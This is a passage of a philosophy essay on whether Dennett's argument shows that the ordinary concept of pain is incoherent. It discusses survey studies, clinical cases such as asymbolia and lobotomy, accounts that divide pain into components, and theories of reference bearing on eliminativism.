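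This is the best survey evidence for Dennett's premise. It is also a problem for Corns, because Tom's remark resembles the card player's, and people didn't simply accept it. But Coninx and her colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a contradiction in meaning from the conflict that arises when someone separates two things that usually occur together. Corns predicts the second sort of conflict, since she agrees that pains are typically unpleasant. Participants also had no explanation for Tom's remark, and they might have been more willing to believe him if they had been told that he had just had brain surgery.

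Tom also denies more than the card player did. The card player said that he felt fine, not that his face did. Tom says that his arm feels perfectly fine, which means that it doesn't hurt in any way. People could find this inconsistent with his having a pain even if they thought that some pains aren't unpleasant.

Very few studies have directly asked ordinary people whether a felt pain can fail to be unpleasant. Researchers could easily test this by describing a patient who points to the place and says that the pain is as strong as ever but no longer feels bad at all, then asking whether he is in pain. A second group could answer the same question about a patient whose pain still feels bad but no longer worries him. If both groups said yes, people would be willing to use the word "pain" for something that isn't unpleasant. If only the second group did, Dennett would have much better support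 for the claim that pain must be awful than he gives in his essay.

### One concept or several

Reuter and Sytsma think their participants accept unfelt pains because they regard pain as a state of the body, which a person may or may not perceive. This view may not be limited to English speakers. Kim, Poth and colleagues (2016), in *Where is your pain?*, asked Americans and South Koreans about referred pain, which is felt in one part of the body when the damage is in another. Large majorities in both groups located the pain in the body, either where the person felt it or where the damage was, and few located it in the mind. However, Borg and colleagues point out that one of the statements, that the pain was "in Jack's mind", sounds like accusing Jack of making it up. People could reject that statement and still think of pain as an experience.

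If people thought of pain only as a state of the body, neither of Dennett's premises would have much appeal. We can be wrong about the state of our own legs, and an inflamed nerve that nobody feels is not awful. Doctors and patients would also mean different things by "pain", since IASP defines it as an experience. Borg and her colleagues find such a complete split hard to believe. Goldberg, Reuter and Sytsma (2022), in *The History of the Concept of Pain*, accept that experts and laypeople differ and look for the origins of the difference in the history of Western medicine.

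Experiments using stories about conjoined twins give some support to each side. In *Experimental Philosophy of Pain*, Sytsma and Reuter describe twins who injure a shared foot. A nurse gives only one of them a painkiller, and when a doctor presses on the foot, only the other says that it hurts. Of the 300 people who passed a comprehension check, 83.7 percent said that there was a pain in the foot and that the painkiller prevented the first twin from feeling it. In the pilot study by Borg and colleagues, twins named Adam and Zed scrape a shared leg, and only Adam says that it hurts. People tended to deny that Zed had pain, averaging 5.70 on the scale used for Maya.

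These answers may be compatible. Perhaps there is a pain in the shared leg, but a person "has pain" only if he feels it. Borg and her colleagues conclude more generally that the ordinary concept is "polyeidic", meaning it contains many ideas. Depending on the situation, people can think of pain as more bodily or more mental, more private or more public, and always unpleasant or only usually so. The focus is on the body when a doctor examines a burned hand, but on what Maya felt when she recalls her fall.

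The later ratings collected by Borg and colleagues show how far the answers can shift with the wording. Their 69 participants agreed that painkillers may mask the experience of pain while the pain itself still exists (5.52). They also agreed that if a painkiller gets rid of the experience, the pain is gone for as long as the drug works (4.93). These statements conflict if "pain" means the same thing in both, but it could refer to something in the body in the first and to an experience in the second. Similarly, we can say that a book weighs two pounds and that millions of people know it by heart without concluding that the concept of a book is incoherent.

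The two results may also have come from different people. If two-thirds of a group think that Sally still has a pain and one-third think that she doesn't, each person may be consistent. The 2021 study gives some evidence against such a split. Most participants' average scores across the 60 statements fell near the middle, between a bodily view and a mental one. Only a handful leaned clearly toward the mental view, and one or two toward the bodily view. With 69 people this is far from conclusive, but it suggests that many of them switched between the two views.

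Borg and colleagues haven't decided whether a concept that allows such switching is incoherent. If "bodily" and "mental" each had their own scale, someone could rate the same pain as entirely bodily and entirely mental, which would be a real conflict. They prefer to treat the two as opposite ends of one scale, so that nobody is at both ends at once. This doesn't quite solve the problem, because a woman who says in the morning that Sally's pain was still there and in the afternoon that it had gone has contradicted herself, even if she never thought both at once. She is consistent only if she meant something different by "pain" each time.

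In *Pain Linguistics*, Coninx, Willemsen and Reuter (2022) propose that the meaning of a pain report includes both an unpleasant feeling and a disruptive state of the body. This makes the concept complex rather than contradictory, since the two usually occur together. But if both were necessary, Greg would not be in pain, because he felt nothing, and neither would someone who hurt with nothing wrong in her body. Most people say that both are in pain. It seems more likely that speakers expect both features but sometimes call something pain when it has only one, which is close to what Corns says about typical pains.

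The clearest conflict in the surveys is over whether a pain can exist when nobody feels it. Dennett might see all this inconsistency as support for his view that people's intuitions about pain can't all be true, but he thought a theorist could settle this particular conflict by choosing one side. The conflict he considered fatal is between the beliefs that pain must be awful and that people can't be wrong about their own pain. People do expect pains to be unpleasant, and they usually trust sufferers, but most of them allowed that Jenny might be wrong.

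## Does dividing pain into components save the concept?

People may expect pains to be unpleasant only because pain and unpleasantness nearly always occur together. In that case, a patient who says she is in pain but doesn't mind it has kept one part of the usual experience and lost another, so she isn't contradicting herself. This is the most popular kind of reply to Dennett. Philosophers were defending versions of it years before his essay, and they still disagree about which part is the pain.

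### A sensation that nobody has to dislike

In *Pain and Evil* (1964), the philosophers R. M. Hare and Gardiner debated whether someone can feel a pain, give it full attention and not dislike it. Hare thought this was possible, in reply to Kurt Baier, who held that we call a sensation a pain only when we dislike it. Gilbert Ryle had said, more cautiously, that pain is a sensation we "ordinarily dislike having".

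Hare points out that people dislike many sensations that aren't pains, such as itches and the feeling of scraping their fingernails down a blackboard. So something besides dislike must set pains apart, and he thinks they are a distinct group of sensations. We could have a word for that group that doesn't imply dislike, just as we have the word "cold". Someone who often dives into chilly water may stop minding it even though it feels as cold as ever, and nobody is puzzled by the sentence "I liked feeling cold". Almost everyone dislikes pain, but Hare says this is because most causes of pain also harm the body.

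Hare also suggests an experiment that anyone can try. Most people can draw the point of a needle gently across their skin and truthfully say that they feel pain but don't dislike it. If we understand them, we can also understand a fakir who claims to feel exactly what we would feel on a bed of nails, apart from the dislike. Hare compares the fakir to a man who says he can jump twenty feet into the air, because we can understand either claim without believing it.

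Baier could reply that the needle causes a prick, not a pain. People in an experiment Hare knew of talked this way. C. A. Keele and R. Smith put chemicals on the raw skin under a blister and had volunteers move an indicator along a scale from "no pain" to "very severe". When the sensation was too weak to be unpleasant, the volunteers tended to call it stinging or pricking instead of pain. But Keele thought they felt the same sensation across the whole range, with unpleasantness added toward the top, so he called all of it "pain" and invented technical names for the lower and upper parts. He could agree with the volunteers about what they felt and disagree only about what to call it.

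Hare concludes that "pain" can mean either the bare sensation or the sensation together with dislike of it. He thinks surgeons and lobotomy patients used the word in both senses without distinguishing them, which makes the case reports hard to interpret.

Hare argues that the word "pain" need not imply dislike, even though children learn it from adults who see them cry or pull away. He says the adults only need to guess correctly once or twice that a child is in pain, and could teach the word just as well if a few pains came without any sign of dislike.

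Gardiner agreed with much of this but thought that Hare made disliking pain sound too much like disliking a smell. We think of pain as something that people fear and that makes them suffer, and this affects how we treat one another. He imagined beings who wound themselves without any sign of suffering. We would probably say that they were insensitive to pain, not that they felt it and didn't mind. Lobotomy patients are different because, before their operations, they knew what pain was like and had learned the word in the normal way.

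In *Pain and Emotion* (1970), Roger Trigg concluded that physical pain is only a sensation, even though it normally disturbs us. How intense it is and how much we dislike it are separate questions. According to Aydede, Grahek followed Trigg in thinking that the sensation has a distinctive quality, which we need in order to classify pains. This quality distinguishes a burn from grief and from an itch, and burns share it with aches and stabbing pains. This gives us some reason to call the sensation "pain" even when it isn't unpleasant.

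According to Bain (2014), in *Philosophy of Pain*, George Pitcher defended the claim that pains are always unpleasant by appealing to the gate in Melzack and Wall's theory. When someone seems to have a pain that isn't unpleasant, Pitcher says, the gate has prevented him from feeling any pain at all. This is hard to reconcile with patients who say that their pain is as strong as ever. Dennett, however, cites Pitcher for the view that the debate about unpleasantness "has no winner". If Hare is right that "pain" has two senses, that would be a fair verdict on Baier and Ryle, since each would have described one of them.

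### Which part is the pain?

Some philosophers think pain is the sensation and unpleasantness is an extra. Hall (1989), in *Are pains necessarily unpleasant?*, describes unpleasantness as a separate state of dislike that probably became associated with the sensation through learning or evolution. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aydede draws a similar conclusion from Dennett's own cases. He says that people who hear the full details learn that an experience that seemed simple has parts, and that it can be pain without the affective part. They don't conclude that there are no pains. He thinks Ploner's stroke patient supports this, since the man had the unpleasantness without the usual sensation and wouldn't call it pain.

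Colin Klein also regards unpleasantness as something added to pain, but he thinks pain is a command from the body rather than a neutral sensation, so the push to protect the body is part of the pain itself. In Griffith and Kind's example, the pain of a sprained ankle is a command to keep weight off it, with a priority perhaps lower than starvation but higher than mild hunger. Klein compares people with asymbolia to someone who hears a policeman shout "Stop or I'll shoot!" and doesn't realize that the policeman is talking to him.

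Grahek thinks being in pain requires unpleasantness as well as the sensation, so a person with asymbolia feels pain without being in pain. In passages that Griffith and Kind quote, Grahek calls pain without unpleasantness a "blunt, fleshless, inert sensation" and says we would be inclined to call it only "mock pain".

In *Is Pain Necessarily Unpleasant*, Carrothers (2023) denies that pain can be divided in any of these ways. He argues that we feel pain when a sensation of pressure, heat or chemical irritation becomes excessively intense, and that pain is always unpleasant and motivating. On this view, people with asymbolia have a higher tolerance and are wrong to call what they feel pain. This would explain why three of them endured such strong electric shocks, but it fits less well with their first calling the shocks painful at a level close to normal.

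### Comparing the cases

The table below compares normal pain with the clinical cases. A question mark means that the evidence is uncertain.

| Case | Sensory component | Affective component | Motivational component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pain | Present | Present | Present |
| Morphine, for a pain that has already begun | Present, perhaps weaker (?) | Perhaps still present (?) | Reduced (?) |
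| Lobotomy | Present | Probably still present (?) | Partly reduced |
| Pain asymbolia | Probably present in those who report pain (?) | Absent or much reduced (?) | Absent or nearly so |
| Ploner's patient | Mostly lost | Present | Present |

The lobotomy row is uncertain partly because "reaction to pain" can mean many things. Hare lists eight, including disliking the pain, wanting to be rid of it, wincing, trying to stop it, talking about it and fearing that it will return. He cites evidence that some patients winced and cried out more after the operation but did less to end the pain. He thinks they probably also disliked it less, since it is hard to see how someone could dislike a pain as much as before but want less to be rid of it.

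However, a lobotomy can weaken all kinds of desires. One patient's son said it would make no difference to his father whether the son announced that he had won a thousand pounds or that he was going outside to shoot himself. A man that apathetic might do little about a pain that still felt terrible. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine and, according to Bain, the neuroscientist Donald Price favor the explanation that lobotomy removes distress about a pain but leaves its immediate unpleasantness.

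There is also some evidence from people without brain damage. Bain describes a 1999 study in which Pierre Rainville and colleagues apparently used hypnosis to change how unpleasant a pain was without changing its sensory component. This suggests that the two can vary separately, but not that either can disappear while the other remains. The only evidence for that comes from the rare and disputed cases in the last two rows of the table.

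### What happens to Dennett's derivation

Whether incorrigibility, the awfulness claim and Dennett's exception contradict one another, and which of them we should reject, depends on what "pain" means.

If pain is the sensation, the awfulness claim is false, because the sensation can occur without being unpleasant. It is also false on Klein's view, because a person can receive the command without suffering from it. On either view, a patient can be right that she is in pain even if she undergoes nothing awful.

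If being in pain requires both the sensation and its unpleasantness, the awfulness claim is true by definition, at least if "awful" just means unpleasant. A patient who has only the sensation but believes she is in pain is then wrong, so incorrigibility is false. But perhaps she believes only that she feels pain, in Grahek's sense. Then her belief is true, and she isn't a counterexample to incorrigibility, because she doesn't believe she is in pain. Grahek sometimes treats what she feels as a real pain, which makes the distinction harder to apply. If it is a real pain, the awfulness claim is false, because what she feels isn't unpleasant.

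If the word has two senses, we can call them bare pain and disliked pain. Each of Dennett's premises is most plausible in a different sense:

- If someone believes she has a bare pain, she has a bare pain.
- If someone has a disliked pain, she is undergoing something awful.

These premises don't show that anyone who believes she has a bare pain is undergoing something awful, because they use "pain" in two different senses.

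Dennett can avoid this mistake by using one sense of "pain" throughout. If he means bare pain, the awfulness claim is false. If he means disliked pain, the claim is true, but the card player may not be an exception, since he may have believed only that he had bare pains.

But Dennett thought the exception was possible even without such patients. The nervous woman in the dentist's chair may believe for a second that she has a disliked pain when she has neither the sensation nor the unpleasantness. Dividing pain into components doesn't help with her case, because if her mistake is possible, incorrigibility is false whatever "pain" means. Most of the people asked about Jenny's ankle seemed willing to accept that.

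Hare can accept it too. He grants that a man who has the sensation "cannot truly deny that he is having it", but this doesn't rule out someone believing he has the sensation when he doesn't.

### A discovery or a decision?

Aydede says the clinical cases show that when the components of pain separate, the sensory part is still pain. The main evidence is that the patients go on using the word "pain". Martinez (2023), in *Grahek-Style Imperativism*, explains this differently. People with asymbolia had only ever felt these sensations as part of ordinary pains, so they naturally call the sensations pain, but that doesn't mean there is nothing more to pain. Similarly, someone who has lost her sense of smell may say she can still taste her coffee, although most of what she used to call its taste is gone.

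Fink (2011), in *Independence and Connections of Pain and Suffering*, proposes a general test for whether a feature is necessary for pain. It isn't necessary if enough competent speakers consistently report pain without it. Fink had always found chocolate sweet until he tried some that was 99 percent pure, which showed him that chocolate doesn't have to be sweet. We might likewise learn from unusual patients that pain doesn't have to be unpleasant.

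Fink bases this method on the instruction in the IASP's 1979 note to accept people's reports of pain, and he uses it to reject the rule in the same note that pain must be unpleasant. He may be right, but this means trusting those reports over the claim that pain is awful, and Dennett asked which of the two we should give up.

Even if we trust a report, we still have to interpret it. Fink describes a woman in India who had a lobotomy for severe cramps. Years later she told her surgeon that the pain was "still agonizing" but that she didn't mind. Fink takes this as an example of pain without unpleasantness. But Hare lists "agony" among the words that imply dislike, and the natural reading of the woman's remark is that she had stopped worrying about a pain that still felt terrible.

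Researchers can discover that pain has parts that sometimes occur separately, but they still have to decide which part to call "pain". Similarly, after astronomers found other bodies like Pluto beyond Neptune, they had to decide whether Pluto was still a planet. There can be good reasons for such a decision. Trigg chooses the sensation because we need it to distinguish pains from itches. IASP has a reason to include unpleasantness, since doctors mainly want to know who is suffering.

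### A part of pain or its companion?

Fink argues that unpleasantness is a separate state that usually accompanies pain, not a part of it. Capsaicin, the chemical that makes chili hot, stimulates the same receptors as harmful things do. If you get some in your eye, you will call it painful. Fink thinks the burning in your mouth has the same quality, so you should call both of them pain or neither. If both are pains, then millions of people enjoy a mild pain when they eat chili, and pain can occur without being unpleasant.

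Unpleasantness also occurs without pain, as in an itch. Fink cites a 2004 brain-imaging study by Tania Singer's group, which found that knowing a partner was in pain activated areas associated with the affective component of pain, but not the sensory areas.

This leaves the question of why an ordinary toothache feels like one thing. Fink thinks the mind binds together experiences that regularly occur at the same time. The rubber hand illusion is another example of binding. If people watch someone stroke a rubber hand while they feel matching strokes on their own hand, they start to experience the rubber hand as part of their body, even though they know it isn't.

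But two things that can exist separately can still form a whole, as milk and coffee do in a latte, or one can be part of the other. The chili example is also inconclusive, since a diner might say that the food burns pleasantly and becomes painful only when it is too hot. To conclude that unpleasantness merely accompanies pain, we have to assume that what remains without it is a whole pain. Fink bases that assumption on the patients' use of the word "pain".

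Dennett's derivation requires only that a person in pain be undergoing something awful. It works equally well whether that awful thing is part of the pain or always comes with it, but the difference matters when we ask whether a person with asymbolia has a whole pain.

### Can part of a pain be a pain?

Griffith and Kind argue that Grahek is committed to three claims that can't all be true:

- Pain is complex.
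- What people with asymbolia experience is not complex.
- What people with asymbolia experience is pain.

If pain must have more than one component, no single component can be a pain. Grahek needs the dissociated experience to be pain, because otherwise it is unclear why we should learn anything about pain from it. But he also needs it to lack something that pain has.

They then ask what a pinprick felt by someone with asymbolia has in common with an ordinary toothache that makes both pains. The only plausible answer seems to be their sensory quality. But if that is enough to make something a pain, the unpleasantness of the toothache isn't part of what makes it one, and pain is simple after all. Grahek explicitly rejected that view. Fink and Klein don't have this problem, because neither thinks pain itself is made up of a sensation and its unpleasantness.

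Griffith and Kind argue that we can't infer that pains are complex from the fact that some simple experience isn't a pain. We would need separate evidence that the experience is one of the parts of an ordinary pain. They are answering the reply that this is only a dispute about a word, and that perhaps the asymbolic experience isn't pain because it lacks some of pain's parts, which would confirm that pain is complex.

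Their argument is strongest if we think of the asymbolic experience as a detached part, like a wheel taken off a bicycle, which isn't itself a bicycle. But a bicycle that has lost its front wheel is still a bicycle, though nobody can ride it. Grahek could say that pain in asymbolia is like the damaged bicycle rather than the wheel, but he would have to give up the idea that a pain must have all its usual parts.

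Duval and Klein suggest how he could do that. They propose that pain may be a cluster kind, whose members share most of a set of properties because common mechanisms make those properties occur together. Biological species may be cluster kinds. Nearly all humans have kidneys, but a person without kidneys who depends on dialysis is still human. Evolution, genes and development might similarly explain why the sensation of pain usually comes with unpleasantness, even though some real pains lack one or the other.

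Duval and Klein admit that the argument about parts and wholes succeeds against anyone who combines Grahek's interpretation with the view that pain has necessary and sufficient conditions. But they argue that one can accept the interpretation without holding that view. Griffith and Kind largely agree. They say their objections to the clinical evidence are the only ones that philosophers who don't believe in such conditions have to answer.

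If pain is a cluster kind, simply counting its components gives odd results. A person with asymbolia may have only one of the three, yet she calls her experience pain. Ploner's patient had two, the unpleasantness and the desire to avoid it, but refused to call his experience pain. Someone who holds this view could give the sensory component more weight, or include many more properties in the cluster, such as the usual causes of pain and its power to hold our attention. Without some account of this kind, the view doesn't settle whether either patient was in pain.

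Corns gives an independent reason to doubt that any one feature makes something a pain. According to Bain's summary, she argues that if pain were just the perception of damage to the body, we would have to count an implausible number of pains as illusions or hallucinations, because pain and damage so often occur separately. This isn't a problem for Hare, who doesn't define the sensation by the information it gives us about the body. But Corns thinks single-feature accounts are inadequate in general and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recommends a view on which pain has several dimensions.

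### Dividing the components again

The components may have parts. According to Bain, Corns argues that a pain's unpleasantness may be separable from its "motivational oomph". She draws partly on neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who distinguishes how much an animal likes a reward from how much it wants it. If she is right, someone could find a pain thoroughly unpleasant but feel no urge to do anything about it.

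Some parts of the sensory component can also be lost while others remain. Ploner's patient seems to have lost the quality of the sensation and most of his ability to locate it, but what he felt still varied with the strength of the laser.

Anyone who identifies pain with one of its components faces a problem if that component can itself be divided. Suppose one patient feels a burning quality but has no idea where it is, while another can point to the place but can't say what the feeling is like. If pain is the sensory component, we have to decide which of these patients has enough of it to be in pain. Dennett asked the same kind of question about pain itself, and dividing pain only raises it again about the components.

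On Martinez's view, this shouldn't surprise us. He thinks of the components as stages in a process that begins with information about the body and ends with action. Early states carry more information about what is happening in, say, an arm, and later ones carry more about what to do. The idea that one brain area produces a finished sensation and another adds unpleasantness to it is too simple. If the stages change gradually from one to the next, it may be partly up to us where one component ends and another begins.

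### Does the ordinary concept survive?

Hare can say he is only distinguishing two senses the word already had. People talk as if intensity and dislike were separate, as Dennett's dental patient does. But they seem to rarely use "pain" for a sensation that isn't unpleasant, and they tended to think Tom contradicted himself when he said his arm felt perfectly fine. Hare would expect some of this, since he says people would use the word for the bare sensation more often if they had more occasion to.

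If we instead adopt a single precise definition, we change how people use the word. When a nurse asks a patient whether he is in pain, she usually wants to know whether he needs relief. If "pain" meant only the sensation, she couldn't learn that from a yes. If it meant the sensation together with its unpleasantness, a yes would be more useful, but she would have to tell the card player that he was wrong about his own pains. As Gardiner points out, pain matters to us largely because people suffer from it, so a definition that leaves out suffering would separate the word from most of our reasons for asking about pain.

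Treating pain as a cluster kind would change less. The nurse could still assume that pains are unpleasant, and the card player could still be an exception. However, this is close to Dennett's own recommendation to stop looking for essential features of pain. He presented this as a revision of the ordinary concept, whereas Corns thinks that people never required pain to have any one feature.

Someone who hears about asymbolia and concludes that some pains don't hurt has changed her beliefs about pain. She has replaced her concept of pain only if she previously thought that a sensation had to hurt to count as pain, and we can't tell from the reaction to Tom whether people think this.

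## If the ordinary beliefs do conflict, does pain not exist?

Suppose the surveys are misleading, and people do believe both that every pain is awful and that nobody can be wrong in believing he is in pain. If morphine patients are as Dennett describes them, these beliefs can't both be true, and nothing has every feature that people attribute to pain. Pains might still exist, since people often have false beliefs about things that exist, as they did when they classed whales as fish. To conclude that there are no pains, we need some reason to think that the word "pain" refers to something only if those beliefs are true.

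### What Dennett concludes

Dennett considers this step at the end of his essay. If there can be no true theory of pain, then human beings don't fit the true theory either, "which lands us with the outrageous conclusion that no one ever feels pain". He answers, "But of course we do", because any adequate theory of pain has to count normal human beings as feeling it. So we would give up a theory that implied nobody had ever had a toothache.

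Many readers nevertheless call Dennett an eliminativist about pain, meaning someone who thinks we should give up the concept. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aydede takes him to conclude that pains "as ordinarily understood" do not exist, since nothing can have contradictory properties. Corns also reads him this way, partly because he wrote in an earlier paper that "there are no pains; 'pain' does not refer". But his argument in that paper was different. He thought that people ordinarily treat pain as a quality nobody can analyze, whereas events in the brain are mechanical, so no brain event could be what they are talking about.

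The best evidence for the eliminativist reading comes from the introduction to *Brainstorms* (1978), the book in which Dennett reprinted the essay. He imagines a society whose members say they have "fatigues" when we would say we are tired. They say that five fatigues in the legs are worth ten in the arms, and they ask our scientists what fatigues are made of and whether the same fatigue can go away and come back. If we answered that there are no such things, they would tell us to run around the block a few times and see. Dennett thinks this reply shouldn't persuade us that fatigues exist, and that pains, beliefs and desires, as people ordinarily understand them, are no better than fatigues. He writes that about such things "I am an eliminative materialist".

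Even in this story, though, we could agree that a runner speaks truly when she says she has fatigues in her legs, if her legs are tired. We just wouldn't look for the objects she seems to be counting. Similarly, "I have a pain in my foot" could be true even if no brain scientist ever finds an item that is the pain. Dennett goes a little further and says that being in pain isn't a "well-behaved theoretical attribute" either. That doesn't show that nobody is in pain, since being untidy isn't such an attribute and many people are untidy.

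Dennett seems to think that a science of the mind shouldn't mention pains, but he doesn't seem to deny that people suffer. Baetu reads him in much the same way in *Pain in Psychology, Biology and Medicine*. Someone can deny that pain, as ordinarily conceived, causes people's behavior and still accept that people feel pain.

### How a word can survive false beliefs

The argument that there are no pains leaves out a theory of reference, which is an account of what makes a word stand for one thing rather than another, or for nothing.

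On the strictest theory, "pain" refers to whatever makes all our ordinary beliefs about pain true, so if two of those beliefs conflict, it refers to nothing. This is plausible for the village barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves, because we know nothing else about him. But the theory is far too strict as a general rule, because a single widespread mistake about whales, such as the belief that they are fish, would have meant that "whale" referred to nothing.

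The philosopher David Lewis proposed a less strict rule. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), he treats everyday psychology as if it were a theory. We collect the platitudes that everyone accepts about what causes a mental state and what it makes people do, and the state is whatever fits them. To allow for mistakes, Lewis requires the state to fit only most of them. If there are five platitudes, a state that fits any three of them qualifies.

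A third approach starts from samples. Adults teach a child the word "pain" when she scrapes her knee or burns her finger, and the word then stands for whatever kind of state those cases belong to. Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained words like "gold" in roughly this way. People can be badly mistaken about gold and still be talking about it, because they have samples of it. Dennett's demand that a theory count normal human beings as feeling pain similarly settles some cases before theorizing begins. This approach works best if the samples have something important in common, but it is not obvious that all pains do.

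### Counting the true beliefs

To see how much depends on the rule, suppose that a man on morphine feels the same sensation as before but without any unpleasantness. Dennett's argument needs this to be true, though the clinical evidence leaves it doubtful. "Pain" could then refer either to the sensation together with its unpleasantness or to the sensation whether or not it is unpleasant. Someone with an ordinary toothache has both, while the man on morphine has only the second.

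| Everyday belief about pain | Sensation with unpleasantness | Sensation, unpleasant or not |
|---|---|---|
| Injury or illness usually causes it | True | True |
| People can usually say where it is | True | True |
| It usually makes people want it to stop | True | True |
| It is always awful | True | False |
| Nobody who believes he has it is wrong | False | True |
| Number of true beliefs | 4 | 4 |

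The last belief is false of the first candidate because the man on morphine believes he is in pain, and he is wrong if pain includes unpleasantness. The table's entry for the second candidate depends on the assumption that nobody makes mistakes about the bare sensation.

If all five beliefs must be true, neither candidate qualifies, and even the toothache isn't a pain. If only most of them must be true, as Lewis's rule says, both qualify. Ordinary pains like the toothache are then pains whichever candidate we choose, but the man on morphine is in pain only if we choose the second. This leaves it unclear which of two things "pain" refers to, which is a much smaller problem than if it referred to nothing.

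We can break the tie, but only by changing the list or giving some beliefs more weight. If the nervous woman at the dentist's can mistake cold water for pain, people can be wrong about the sensation too, and the second candidate drops to three. If we add the belief that people on morphine can have pains they don't mind, the second candidate gains one. Or we might think the belief that pain is awful should count for more than the rest, since awfulness is the main reason anyone cares about pain.

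An eliminativist can use this last idea. Some women called witches lived alone and knew a lot about herbs, so several everyday beliefs about witches were true of them. But they had no magic powers, so we say that there were no witches, not that witches were ordinary women. Magic was so central to the concept that other true beliefs could not make up for its absence. If incorrigibility or awfulness is as central to the concept of pain, a state that lacks it isn't pain, even if most of our beliefs about pain are true of that state.

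To show that there are no pains, the eliminativist needs both awfulness and incorrigibility to be as important to pain as magic is to witches. People's responses to the evidence suggest that neither is. People stopped believing in witches once they stopped believing in magic, but hearing about lobotomy patients doesn't lead them to doubt that there are headaches. And if awfulness alone were the feature we couldn't give up, ordinary headaches would still have it, so they would still be pains.

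### "Normally" instead of "essentially"

Kaufman concedes more to Dennett than Lewis would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepts that if the ordinary conception of pain did include both requirements, then strictly speaking nothing corresponds to it. But he thinks we can replace it with one so similar that nobody needs to be alarmed. We would say that pains are normally, rather than essentially, awful, and that people are normally right, rather than infallible, about being in pain.

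The new claims don't conflict with Dennett's exception. If 10,000 people believe they are in pain and 99 percent of them are right, 100 are wrong. If 99 percent of the 9,900 real pains are awful, another 99 people have pains that aren't awful. As many as 199 people could then believe they are in pain while undergoing nothing awful, and the card player might be one of them.

This is very close to what Dennett recommends. On Lewis's rule, though, there is nothing to replace, because the word "pain" referred to the same states all along and we have only corrected one of our beliefs about them.

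Kaufman and Dennett both rely on the word "normally", however, and a pain can be abnormal in more ways than the card player's.

### Mad pain

Lewis discusses the extreme case in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, where he imagines a madman whose pain comes from moderate exercise on an empty stomach, not from cuts and burns. The pain doesn't make him groan or want to be rid of it. Instead it makes him think about mathematics, cross his legs and snap his fingers. Lewis thinks such a man could exist and really be in pain.

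This is a problem for functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. *Mad, Martian, but not mad Martian pain* (2004) explains that, on this view, to be in pain is just to be in a state that plays the pain role, and nothing in the madman seems to play that role. If we looked only at him, he would fail both the "most" rule and the "all" rule.

Lewis solves this by looking at other people. In human beings, some brain state typically has the causes and effects of pain. The madman is in pain because he is human and is in that state, even though it has different causes and effects in him. In a postscript to *Radical Interpretation* (1983), Lewis uses the case to correct his earlier habit of interpreting a person as if that person were the only one of his kind.

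The card player could be a mild case of mad pain if lobotomy leaves intact the state that plays the pain role in most people. Lewis adds that a state's being pain and its feeling painful are "one and the same". So on his view, if the card player is in pain at all, the pain feels painful to him.

Lewis's view has the odd consequence that whether I am in pain depends on what happens in other people. Suppose a new drug spread through the water supply and most people stopped minding their injuries. The few who had drunk only rainwater would still scream when they burned themselves, but they would now be the exceptions. Surely they would be in as much pain as before. Lewis could reply that "normal" means normal for humans over their whole history, or before the drug, but then he has to explain why that is the right comparison.

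Edward Elliott's draft *Of Mice and Madmen* raises a more general objection. If we decide which state is pain by what is typical in a population, we could reinterpret any one person's states as we liked, because one unusual person hardly affects what is typical. Someone who seems to be enjoying herself could count as being in pain. Elliott doesn't take this as a reason to reject Lewis's kind of functionalism, but the objection suggests that typical causes and effects aren't enough to settle what a particular person feels.

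These difficulties do little to support eliminativism. They concern people who are very unlike the rest of us, and ordinary toothaches are pains on any reasonable account of what is normal.

### Hardcastle's case

Valerie Hardcastle's argument in *The Myth of Pain* doesn't require the ordinary beliefs to conflict. As Corns presents it, she thinks people ordinarily take pain to be a simple sensation that is always conscious and always awful, but that biologists have instead found two systems. One monitors the body's tissues, using information about pressure, temperature and chemicals. The other suppresses the first when a person has to fight or run, and strengthens it when things are calm. That would help to explain why pain matches injury so poorly.

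Hardcastle considers the reply that pain is one experience with several aspects, as a thing we see has a shape and a color. She answers that we never see a shape without some color, whereas the location of a pain, its quality, the suffering and our reaction to the suffering often occur separately. When one of them is missing, the brain doesn't fill it in. She thinks using one word for all four is misleading and harms patients. Doctors who can find no physical cause for a chronic pain may treat it as a psychiatric problem, and a single rating of how much it hurts can't show that two drugs change a pain in different ways.

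Corns replies that ordinary speakers aren't to blame for this. They talk about burning, stabbing and throbbing pains, whereas doctors ask them for a number from one to ten. Ordinary speakers also don't usually deny that a chronic pain is real just because nobody can find its cause. Corns also doubts the two-system explanation. After an amputation, people may feel pain in the missing limb, although the nerve endings that would have carried signals from it are gone. It is hard to see how weak suppression of those signals could cause the pain.

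The philosopher Timothy Bayne, whom Corns quotes, noticed a more basic problem. Hardcastle ends her book by urging doctors to do more about pain in infants and children, which would be strange advice if there were no pain. Corns compares this to arguing that phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, doesn't exist, and then offering a better theory of phlogiston. Hardcastle could say that she has given the word "pain" a new meaning. But if the new meaning covers the same headaches and burns, she seems to have corrected a mistake about pain. The belief that pain is simple is one false belief among many, and it implies that there are no pains only under the strictest rule of reference.

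### Dropping the word from science

Corns distinguishes two kinds of eliminativism. Traditional eliminativists want to remove a term from everyday speech because it doesn't refer to anything, while scientific eliminativists want to remove it from science because it isn't useful there. Corns accepts only the scientific kind for pain, and thinks scientists should probably stop using the word "pain" in their generalizations.

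Her reason is that many mechanisms contribute to pain, and each particular pain results from its own combination of them. Researchers will therefore make more reliable predictions by talking about the mechanisms than by talking about pain. Some evidence suggests that the brain has nothing dedicated to pain alone. Gligorov (2025), in *Eliminativism Redux*, cites a 2016 study by Tim Salomons and colleagues in which other kinds of stimulation activated the brain areas usually associated with pain to a similar extent. This happened even in people who lack the receptors for harmful stimuli.

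But researchers have also had some success in generalizing about pain. Baetu describes work by Tor Wager and colleagues, who could predict quite accurately from brain activity how much pain people would report when a hot object touched them. In a later study, the group found brain activity that tracked people's pain ratings but not the strength of the stimulus. These generalizations are useful, and it is hard to see how the researchers could have looked for them without the concept of pain.

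Even if Corns is right about science, it doesn't follow that there are no pains. No mature science has laws about Tuesdays, but there are Tuesdays. One might object that we use "pain" to explain what people do and don't use "Tuesday" that way, so Corns offers friends as a closer comparison. People explain and predict a great deal by saying that two people are friends, although no single mechanism produces or destroys all friendships. Someone can also lie about being a friend, just as someone can lie about being in pain, and it is hard to make sense of such lies if friendship and pain don't exist.

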